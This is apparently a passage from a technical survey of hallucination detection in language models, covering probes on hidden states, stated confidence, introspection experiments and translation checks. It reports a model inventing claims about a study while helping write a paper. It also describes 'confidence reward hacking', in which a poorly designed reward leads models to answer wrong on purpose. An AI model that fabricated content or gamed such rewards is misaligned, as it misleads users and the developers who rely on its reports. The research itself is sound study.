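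Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They measured self-disagreement on ten answers from one model and the total score on two answers from each of the five, so both scores used the same number of samples. The total score had the higher average AUROC on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 0.13 on German-English translation. The practical improvement was smaller. When each score was used to discard the worst-scoring fifth of HotpotQA answers, 69.2% of the remaining answers were correct with the total score, against 66.2% with self-disagreement alone.

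The method helped least where there are many good answers, as in summarising, because models then disagree even when all of them are right.

They also tried two larger commercial models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions. Self-disagreement, measured by a score that behaves much like semantic entropy, had an AUROC of only 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding other models raised these to 0.70 and 0.58, so even the combined score was not much better than guessing for Claude. The results are consistent with the finding that stronger models make proportionally more self-consistent errors, though both models are several generations old and newer ones may behave differently.

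Comparing models' answers exposes an error only if the models do not share it. *HalluScore* (2026) found considerable overlap in the questions on which related models hallucinate: 61.6% for Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and 66.8% for Grok 4 with and without reasoning. But two models can fail on the same question and still give different wrong answers, which would expose the error. Tan and colleagues compared the answers themselves and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had a self-consistent error. Those two models come from different developers, and the overlap in wrong answers may well be higher within a model family.

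## Classifiers trained on hidden states

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. Unlike methods that compare repeated answers, it needs only one answer, and some probes work before the model has written anything.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. To build one, researchers

1. collect a model's answers to a set of questions,
2. label each answer as correct or hallucinated,
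3. run each question and answer through the model and store the hidden state $u$ at one chosen layer and token,
4. fit a weight for each number in $u$, so that hallucinated answers tend to score high and correct ones low, and
5. turn the score of a new answer into a probability.

If $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ a constant, the probability of a hallucination is

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(w^{\top}u + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

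Suppose the hidden state has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (0.6, 0.4, 1.0) and the constant is −0.3. The score is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.0, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. A real hidden state has thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily separate the two groups in its training data using a pattern unrelated to the difference it is meant to detect.

How well a classifier works depends on which layer it reads, because early layers have done little processing and the last ones mainly prepare the next token. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, trained a separate classifier on each layer of Qwen2.5 7B. On one set of questions, the AUROC rose from 0.77 before the first layer to 0.89 a little past the middle, then fell to 0.84 at the end. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes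 (PEP)*, found that the best layer varied between models. It was typically nine from the end in a 28-layer model and seven from the end in a 64-layer one.

The choice of which token's hidden state to give the classifier matters because, in a decoder-only model, each hidden state reflects only the text up to that point. The state at the end of the question may indicate that the question is hard, but it can't reflect a mistake the model has yet to make. The state at the end of the answer covers the question and the full answer, but it may contain more information about punctuation than about the fact being checked.

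### From constructed sentences to real answers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network to classify sentences as true or false from an LLM's hidden state at the last token. They used sentences about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and made most of the false ones by swapping in a random value, as in "Hydrogen has an atomic number of 34". They trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

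Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same results. For Llama 2 7B, average accuracy at layer 16 was 83% in both experiments, and at the last layer it was 71% in the original and 73% in the repeat. The original accuracy at layer 16 ranged from 69% for sentences about elements to 92% for sentences about cities. A language model that was shown a few labelled examples and asked whether a sentence was true was right only about 54% of the time.

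Random swaps produce sentences that current models are unlikely to write, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues therefore chose false values that the model rated as likely. Accuracy at layer 16 dropped to 74% for a classifier trained on the original sentences and 77% for one trained on the harder ones.

They then tested the method on text the models had written. They asked Llama 2 7B and OPT 6.7B each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. Classifiers trained on some quiz websites and tested on another averaged between 56% and 59% accuracy, not much better than guessing, and adjusting the threshold didn't help.

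This test is harder than most because it includes about as many right answers as wrong ones for each question, so a classifier can't succeed by recognising difficult questions. But both models are small and old, and Servedio and colleagues suggest that larger ones might do better.

### Probes for semantic entropy

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) also used a linear probe, but trained it to predict whether a model's answers to a question would vary in meaning. The training labels come from samples of the model's answers, so the method doesn't require known correct answers.

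For each question, they generated one likely answer and stored its hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers and computed the discrete semantic entropy, $H$. To turn the entropies into high and low labels, they chose the threshold $\gamma$ that makes the two groups as uniform as possible:

$$\gamma^{*} = \arg\min_{\gamma}\left[\sum_{H_j<\gamma}(H_j-\bar{H}_{\text{low}})^2 + \sum_{H_j\geq\gamma}(H_j-\bar{H}_{\text{high}})^2\right]$$

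where $\bar{H}_{\text{low}}$ and $\bar{H}_{\text{high}}$ are the group averages. If four questions have entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.6 and 1.8, a threshold between 0.2 and 1.6 gives a total of 0.04, while one between 0 and 0.2 gives 1.52. Once the probe is trained, it needs no sampling.

The probes distinguished high entropy from low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. They did only slightly worse when they used the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. However, one dataset, BioASQ, contains many yes-no questions, which leave little room for different answers, so a probe could do well on it by recognising the type of question.

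Kossen and colleagues also used the same probes to detect wrong answers. On the tasks used for training, the probes did about as well as ones trained directly on correctness, with average differences of less than 3 AUROC points. On new tasks, they outperformed the correctness-trained probes by 2 to 11 points but did worse than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. They presumably share its main weakness, since a mistake that the model repeats every time is labeled as low entropy in training.

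### Particular tokens and invented names

Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer. If a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which lies on the coast", a probe should therefore detect the error better at "Sydney" than at "coast". But Servedio and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the signal transfers poorly between tasks. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, add that Orgad and colleagues' probes generalised little better than a baseline using the model's output scores.

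A single probability for a long answer also doesn't show which part is wrong. Mrykhin and Malykh report that Obeso and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to flag individual entities, such as names, while the model was still writing. To improve detection, Obeso and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights, with a penalty to keep the model's text from changing much.

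### Detectors from 2026

Newer detectors change different parts of the procedure. Mrykhin and Malykh change the input by inserting a few learned vectors, usually before the text. They train these vectors together with the probe's weights while the language model stays fixed. The vectors alter the hidden states so that right and wrong answers are easier to separate. This method beat an ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen3 32B on trivia questions, the AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.87. Training is much slower because every step requires running the language model, and training took about 27 hours for one 32-billion-parameter model.

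Sharma and colleagues change how the hidden states are summarised. Their detector, LOTUS, uses nine middle layers and every token of the answer. For each number in the hidden state, it records the maximum over the tokens, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles for the change from one layer to the next. For Qwen2.5 7B this gives about 154,000 numbers per answer. LOTUS reduces each table $X$ of layers by features to a much smaller table,

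$$G = U_L^{\top} X\, U_F$$

where $U_L$ combines the layers into four or five patterns and $U_F$ combines the features into 64. The method chooses these patterns, without using any labels, to preserve as much of the variation between answers as possible. The result is 896 numbers, which go to an ordinary classifier. LOTUS did better than the strongest competing detector in six of eight comparisons, though in two of them by less than 0.002.

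The D-Score (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) uses hidden states without training a classifier. It puts the hidden states of all the tokens side by side in a matrix and computes the singular values, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The score counts the singular values that are at least $1/\tau$ of the largest one. If the values are 10, 6, 3 and 0.5 and $\tau$ is 4, the cutoff is 2.5 and the score is 3. The idea is that an unsupported claim may conflict with other information in the model and so spread the hidden states over more directions.

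A user still has to choose the layer, $\tau$ and a decision threshold, which requires some labelled data. Raimondi and colleagues report results for each model's best layer, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. They acknowledge that the D-Score could partly reflect the length and complexity of a text, since it cannot exceed the number of tokens.

In *MultiHaluDet*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) tested detection in several languages. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate two English datasets into French, Bangla and Amharic. Their detector computes simple statistics, such as the size and spread of the hidden state, at 32 points through the model. It combines these with next-token probabilities and passes them through a neural network and then six further classifiers.

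| Detector | AUROC on familiar kinds of data | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt vectors | 0.52–0.88 | 0.52–0.63 on a dataset left out of training |
| LOTUS | 0.79–0.92 on new questions from the same dataset | 0.77–0.87 on another model's answers, after alignment |
| D-Score | 0.57–0.67 with the best layer | Not applicable, as it has no trained classifier |
| MultiHaluDet | 0.98–0.99 in English | 0.95–0.96 in French, 0.86–0.89 in Bangla, 0.73–0.79 in Amharic |

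The gains from the learned prompt vectors largely disappear on new kinds of questions. Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of their three datasets (trivia, school mathematics and medical questions) and tested on the third. An ordinary probe had an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.57. The prompt vectors raised it from 0.55 to 0.63 when the test set was trivia, but lowered it from 0.57 to 0.52 when the test set was mathematics.

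A LOTUS detector trained on one model works on another only after an extra step, because each model's hidden states have their own coordinates. Sharma and colleagues ran the same answers through two models and fitted a regression from one model's 896 numbers to the other's. The transferred detector came within 2 to 6 AUROC points of one trained on the second model. Without the regression, its AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.64. They did not test transfer to a different dataset, where the other probes did worst.

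The MultiHaluDet scores look far better than the rest, but the test may have been much easier. For the trivia dataset, Alvi and colleagues took the correct answers from the dataset itself and the wrong ones from a small model, Gemma 2 2B. A classifier could do well by learning to tell reference answers from a model's writing. The detector used hidden states from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, neither of which wrote any of the answers. The low scores in Amharic are plausible, since both models probably saw little Amharic in training, but people writing in Amharic might ask quite different questions from those in a translated English dataset.

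### Questions shared between training and test data

Even good results on "new" answers can be misleading. Sharma and colleagues generated ten answers per question. If researchers put 75% of all the answers into the training set at random, the chance that a question ends up in both sets is

$$1 - 0.75^{10} - 0.25^{10} \approx 94\%$$

If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test data, a detector can score well by memorizing which questions the model tends to get wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that the published code for HARP, an earlier hidden-state detector, split its data this way. When they kept all the answers to a question together, HARP's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.68 on one dataset, and by 4 to 13 points across two models and four datasets. LOTUS's AUROC would have been 2 to 12 points higher with the easier split.

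Even when the questions are separated, a detector can still learn what difficult questions look like in general. Sharma and colleagues so also calculated a within-question AUROC, which compares right and wrong answers only within the same question. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets 0.5. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, HARP's AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.78 to 0.68 under this measure, and LOTUS's fell from 0.88 to 0.82. Part of each detector's success had therefore come from recognising difficult questions.

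### What hidden states add to the output

A probe may do well on its own and still be of little use to someone who already has the model's output, its token probabilities and several sampled answers. Li, Ma and Wang tested this with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built a strong baseline from five kinds of information:

- which answer the model gave
- the answer's form, such as its length
- its full text (or, for multiple choice, the text of the chosen option)
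- token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and, on the open-ended task, the model's stated confidence
- the prompt

They trained one classifier on each kind and another to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden states, and measured the gain:

$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline} + \text{hidden states}) - \text{AUROC}(\text{baseline})$$

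Both tasks came from computer security. One was multiple choice. In the other, which was open-ended, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and had to give its identifier in a public catalogue. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier not in the catalogue.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
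| Llama, open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The gain of about 0.004 on the open-ended task was 0.0040 for Llama and 0.0043 for Qwen. The Qwen figure comes from a version in which the researchers rewrote each identifier as a separate statement that it exists and used the hidden states for that statement. The 0.039 gain on multiple choice is for Llama, after the researchers added Llama's full explanation to the baseline. Every gain in the table is statistically distinguishable from zero.

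A probe can score well on its own but add little to token probability, because the hidden states and the output may carry the same information. For example, if token probability scored 0.94, a probe that ranked outputs in the same order could also score 0.94, but combining the two would change nothing.

The gain from adding hidden states also depends on how many ranking errors the baseline makes. Qwen's open-ended baseline ranked 98.9% of pairs correctly, so the most it could gain was 1.1 percentage points. The gains are much more similar when measured as a share of the baseline's errors. Adding hidden states removed about 14% of these errors on the open-ended task for both models. On multiple choice, it removed 16% to 17% for Qwen and for Llama when the baseline included Llama's full response.

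The open-ended baseline used only the identifier and reached an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The model often invented the same false identifiers in response to different prompts, and these could appear in both the training and test data, so a classifier could score well by learning which ones were false. Li, Ma and Wang could not estimate from their data how well any of the detectors would do on identifiers they had never seen. The tiny open-ended gain may therefore be a poor guide to the gain on newly invented names or references.

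A weak baseline can make hidden states look much more valuable than they are. When the researchers removed from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline both token probabilities and agreement between samples, its AUROC fell to 0.568 and the gain from adding hidden states rose to 0.257. But the combined detector scored 0.825, down from 0.849 with all the information.

The results are more favourable to probes when repeated sampling is impractical. On multiple choice, probes using only the hidden states beat the entire original baseline for both models, even though that baseline used six answers per question.

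### What a probe measures

A probe can use anything in the hidden states that correlates with its labels. This might be truth, the model's uncertainty, the question's difficulty or topic, or the wording of the answer. Kossen and colleagues cite several papers suggesting that models have a "truthfulness" direction, along which correct and incorrect statements differ. If so, a probe that found this direction should work on any subject.

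Some of the evidence supports this. Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers worked on topics missing from their training data, so they had learned more than a list of subjects. Servedio and colleagues' classifiers could still tell true statements from false ones in harder sentences, where the false statements were often more probable and a detector that only looked for improbable text would have failed. The within-question results also show that LOTUS detects more than difficulty, because they compare answers to the same question.

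A classifier trained on hidden states may respond to an answer's wording rather than its truth. Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers on the vectors that represent the answer's tokens before the first layer, where the model has not yet used any context. These reached an AUROC of 0.82 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.88 for the best layer, so most of the signal on that dataset was available from the words in the answer. Word choice might correlate with errors for many reasons. For example, false answers may repeat familiar phrases from popular myths.

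Wording might also explain why LOTUS separates answers to the same question so much better than the classifiers of Servedio and colleagues. Sharma and colleagues labelled an answer correct if its wording or meaning was close enough to a reference, so the labels may partly reflect how the model phrased its answer. They also used newer models and far more of each hidden state than Servedio and colleagues did. No one has run both detectors on the same answers, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

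Poor transfer between tasks is the most serious objection to the idea of a general truth direction. If probes found one, training them on trivia and mathematics should help with medical questions, but the AUROC there was 0.51 for an ordinary probe and 0.53 with prompt vectors. The model may have lacked the medical knowledge to recognise its errors, but that can't fully explain the result, because the same probes also transferred badly to trivia and mathematics.

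The evidence that hidden states represent uncertainty is stronger. Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions of high entropy fell too, although it had been trained without passages. The questions were unchanged, so the probe can't have been responding only to their topic or wording. Kossen and colleagues also found that high entropy was much easier to predict from hidden states than correctness was.

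Raimondi and colleagues expect the D-Score to find only errors that conflict with information in the model, which is a more limited claim than that a general truth direction exists. To test this, they kept only the correct texts and the hallucinations that the model flagged when asked. The results support their claim weakly at best. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for Llama 3 8B, but only from 0.64 to 0.65 for Vicuna 7B, and it didn't rise at all for Llama 2 7B.

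The model that wrote an answer may not be the best one to check it. Mrykhin and Malykh trained a detector on each of several models and tested it on answers written by the others. The largest model was usually the best detector, whichever model had written the answer. A probe on a larger model may succeed because that model has more knowledge for recognising the mistake. If so, the probe measures something about the model reading the answer rather than the one that wrote it.

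A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information, but not that the model uses it. To show that it does, researchers have to change the hidden states. Ferrando and colleagues did this for known and unknown names, but not for true and false statements.

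## Asking the model whether it knows

If a model's hidden states indicate that an answer may be wrong, the model might be able to report this when asked. Researchers call such reports introspection, and any chatbot user can ask for one. Xu and colleagues used the word differently, to describe people examining a model's internals to trace source contributions.

### Four ways to ask

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two procedures on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In the first, called P(True), a model answers a question and then sees the question again with its own answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability the model gives to "(A)". Without examples in the prompt, typical answers scored close to 50%, but adding twenty worked examples improved the calibration. Showing the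 model several of its own answers to the same question also helped, mainly when the answers were short, so P(True) can also use disagreement between answers.

In the second procedure, P(IK), for "I know", the model estimates the probability that it will answer correctly before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model to predict the share that were right. They added an extra output to the model for this prediction, so P(IK) is close to a probe, except that they retrained the whole model as well. On new trivia questions, the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864. Without further training, its AUROC was 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on story completion.

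Adding a document to the prompt also changed P(IK), although the training had included no documents. For the question of which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) was 18% without a document and 78% with a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in the prompt.

A simpler method is to have the model write its confidence as a percentage. The number can come before or after the model's written reasoning, and *CALIBER* (2026) points out that this position determines what information the number can reflect.

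The last method is to ask the model to check its answer in a new turn. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that, during the writing of the paper, Claude Fable 5 supplied accurate tables along with three invented claims about the study's design. When challenged, it replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." But Sánchez had already noticed inconsistencies and checked the documents, so the admission is weak evidence that a routine request would have exposed the errors.

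### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, says it is 90% sure of each, and gets 70 right. It is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts answers with similar stated confidence into groups and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the total number of answers, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share of the group's answers that are right and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average stated confidence. This model's answers all fall in one group, so its ECE is 0.20.

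The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table compares three ways the model could report its confidence in the same 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
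| 95% for 50 answers (45 right), 85% for the other 50 (25 right) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

Reporting 70% confidence for every answer gives perfect calibration but doesn't help find the 30 errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes this problem. The model in the last row is as overconfident as the one in the first, but its lower number does indicate a higher risk of error.

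### Recent models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Some were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always saying 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these figures do not measure calibration alone.

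Confidence was less reliable on harder tasks. Sánchez had six models answer each of 41 questions about finance and insurance three times by searching a folder of documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, the models stated a confidence of at least 80% for 72% of their wrong answers. However, the automatic grader had marked some right answers wrong, and a provisional correction lowers this share to about half.

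In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). It was still more likely to settle the conjectures it rated highly. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) found that Microsoft-Decision-1 was similarly overconfident on medical questions, but that its chosen answers were more likely to be correct when it gave them a higher probability.

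| Model and task | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, open conjectures | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1, rheumatology | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, document search | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5, document search | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The last two rows are calculated from the counts Sánchez gives for four bands of confidence, so they ignore differences within a band. GPT-5.6 Sol put 118 of its 123 answers in the top band, so most of its answers cannot be ranked against each other.

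### Knowledge of itself or of the question

A model could predict its own errors simply by recognising hard questions. Another model could recognise them too, so researchers compare a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it.

Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 46%, compared with 41% on questions that only B answered correctly. B's average was 48% on the questions only B answered correctly and 41% on those only A answered correctly. The predictions therefore contained only a little information specific to each model.

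Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found that a model had no advantage over another model in predicting whether it would answer correctly. They trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the two models could also see the answers, Qwen was better at judging both its own answers and Llama's, probably because it knew more of the correct answers.

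Agreement between models may hide a small advantage in predicting a model's correctness from its own hidden states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used probes instead of asking the models. They found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions. On those questions, anything that predicts one model's success also predicts the other's. On factual questions where only one of the two was right, a probe on the model's own hidden states did about 5% better than one on the other model's. There was no such gap in mathematics, which makes sense if models store different facts but have difficulty with the same calculations.

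Tests of how well models predict their own behaviour have also given mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour did better than a second model trained on the same records. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a second model did as well as the model itself, and in *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), an outside model given a record of past behaviour did better. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models.

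A confidence score can help detect hallucinations even if it reflects only how difficult the question is. But in that case, it may be better to get the score from a stronger model.

### Injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested self-reports more directly by changing the hidden states of Claude models and asking whether they noticed. To represent a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. This gives a vector $v$, which Lindsey added to the hidden state $h$ at one layer with strength $\alpha$:

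$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A response counted as a success only if it reported the injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. Injecting the same vectors did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no. When Lindsey did not mention injections and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had noticed the concept.

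In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied a smaller one.

| Study and model | Detected | Detected and named | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | At least 20% | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Qwen3 235B, best layers | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
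| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B, best layer | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| The same model with refusals weakened | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

The last row gives the results after removing a direction linked to refusals from the hidden states. The proposed explanation is that chat training teaches models to deny having thoughts. The version of Gemma without chat training reported injections about as often when there were none as when there were some.

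Detecting an injection seems to be separate from identifying it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. At one layer and strength, it answered "yes" in 29% of trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, though its detection rate at that setting was higher.

Models that detect an injected concept may be responding to anything unusual, whether it comes from the prompt or from a change to their hidden states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt described the model as obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often labelled these trials as injections, and still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart when "manipulated text" was one of the options.

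None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell that its own answer is false. An injected concept is out of place in the conversation, whereas an invented birthday is the expected kind of answer to the question.

Another of Lindsey's experiments more closely resembles asking a model to check its answer in a new turn. Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the hidden states before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report therefore depended on more than the visible text. When a model invents a date, however, the date is its own output, so the same mechanism might lead it to confirm the answer.

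### When stated confidence and internal signals disagree

A model's stated confidence can lack information that its internal signals contain. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images. On clear images, its internal confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.92, but its stated confidence, which hardly varied, scored 0.49. The model was usually right and usually confident, so both measures had a low expected calibration error (ECE) despite this difference.

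Lederman and Mahowald found something similar in trials where the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the later layers suppressed this signal.

Stated confidence sometimes matches or beats probability-based confidence. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1's stated confidence and its token probabilities had almost the same AUROC (0.648 and 0.644), but the stated confidence was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.152 against 0.442. Rescaling the token probabilities removed most of that advantage. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.812 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence on questions about tables, against 0.507 for P(True). The best signal seems to depend on the model and the task,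 so users need labelled examples to choose one.

### Rewarding honest uncertainty

Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule for tests that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. The same rule can also serve as a reward in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between accuracy and the number of questions the model answers.

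Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 40% chance on each of 40 others. If it answers them all, it will get 70 right and 30 wrong on average. If it declines to answer the 40 harder questions, it will get 54 right and 6 wrong on average. Accuracy on the questions it answers rises from 70% to 90%, but the user gets 16 fewer right answers.

Developers can instead reward accurate confidence, but a badly chosen reward encourages deliberate mistakes. Suppose a right answer earns $w$ points and the model loses the squared error of its stated confidence. If it has a probability $q$ of being right and reports this honestly, its expected reward is

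$$wq - q(1-q)$$

A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% receives a reward of zero. An honest attempt with probability $q$ of being correct does better only if $q > 1 - w$. With $w = 0.5$, the model therefore gains by deliberately answering wrong whenever its chance of being correct is below 50%. With $w = 1$, this incentive disappears. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it occurs on practical datasets.

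*CalibraRL* (2026) combines a penalty for inaccurate confidence with a reward for abstaining when appropriate. The combination lowered ECE for both models tested on all three question sets, and removing either part made the models less truthful. *SAVOR* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images. Removing its calibration rewards made the model's stated confidence less accurate but hardly changed the accuracy of its answers. Calibration can therefore improve without the answers becoming much more or less accurate.

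A separate model can also act as the judge, which leaves the original model unchanged. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on records of which questions eight models had answered correctly, then used its scores to decide which of Llama 3 70B's answers to keep. With errors limited to 5% of the answers kept, these scores gave 30% more coverage than Llama's own probabilities did. The judge worked well on models it had not seen in training, but less well on new datasets, where it needed some labelled examples to recalibrate its scores.

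## Comparing the output with the source or with evidence

Another way to detect hallucinations is to compare the finished text with its source or with outside evidence.

### Sentence similarity and two-way entailment

A sentence encoder is a network that turns a sentence into one vector. A multilingual encoder should give a German sentence and its English translation nearly the same vector, and should give an unrelated English sentence a different one. Dale and colleagues used two such encoders, LASER and LaBSE, and scored each translation by the cosine similarity between its vector and the source's.

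Dale and colleagues also tried a model that estimates the probability that one text entails another, trained on XNLI, a collection of entailment examples in 15 languages. They multiplied the probability that the source entails the translation by the probability that the translation entails the source, so the method flags omissions as well as additions. For example, if a translation leaves out half the source, the model might estimate a probability of 0.95 that the source entails the translation but only 0.05 that the translation entails the source, giving a score of about 0.05.

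Their last external detector was COMET-QE, which predicts how people would rate a translation. The table gives the results on the German-English set.

| Detector | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall, all | AUROC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |
| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
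| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |

LaBSE and XNLI are clearly better than log-probability (0.830) at finding hallucinations of all types.

Dale and colleagues attribute the difference between LaBSE and LASER to their training. LaBSE learned to rank a sentence's true translation above other candidates by a margin, which trained it to distinguish better matches from worse ones. LaBSE was the only detector that clearly scored full hallucinations below partial ones and partial ones below all other translations. LASER's scores had the same order on average but overlapped heavily, and many of the translations it flagged were correct. XNLI's scores were nearly all close to 0 or 1, so they separate full hallucinations from correct translations but give little indication of how serious an error is.

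### Why a quality estimator misses the worst translations

COMET-QE did worse on fully detached hallucinations than on hallucinations in general, although every other detector in the table found them easier.

The likely reason is its training data. Quality estimators learn from translations that people have rated, and very few of those are terrible. The data therefore has many examples of good and slightly flawed translations, but almost none of fluent sentences unrelated to the source. The model may give an unrelated sentence such as "The staff were very friendly and helpful" a low score, but not reliably a lower one than it gives a clumsy translation with a wrong name.

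Developers have since added bad translations to the data used to train quality metrics. *xCOMET* (2023) describes pairing a German headline about a low-flying military jet frightening tourists in Portugal with the unrelated text "And best with a deal. I am cautiously optimistic that this will work." *MetricX-24* (2024) reports that training Google's metric on synthetic examples, including unrelated and incomplete translations, made it more robust to nearly all the failures tested. The test examples were also synthetic, so natural hallucinations might be harder to detect.

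### Classifiers trained on corrupted text

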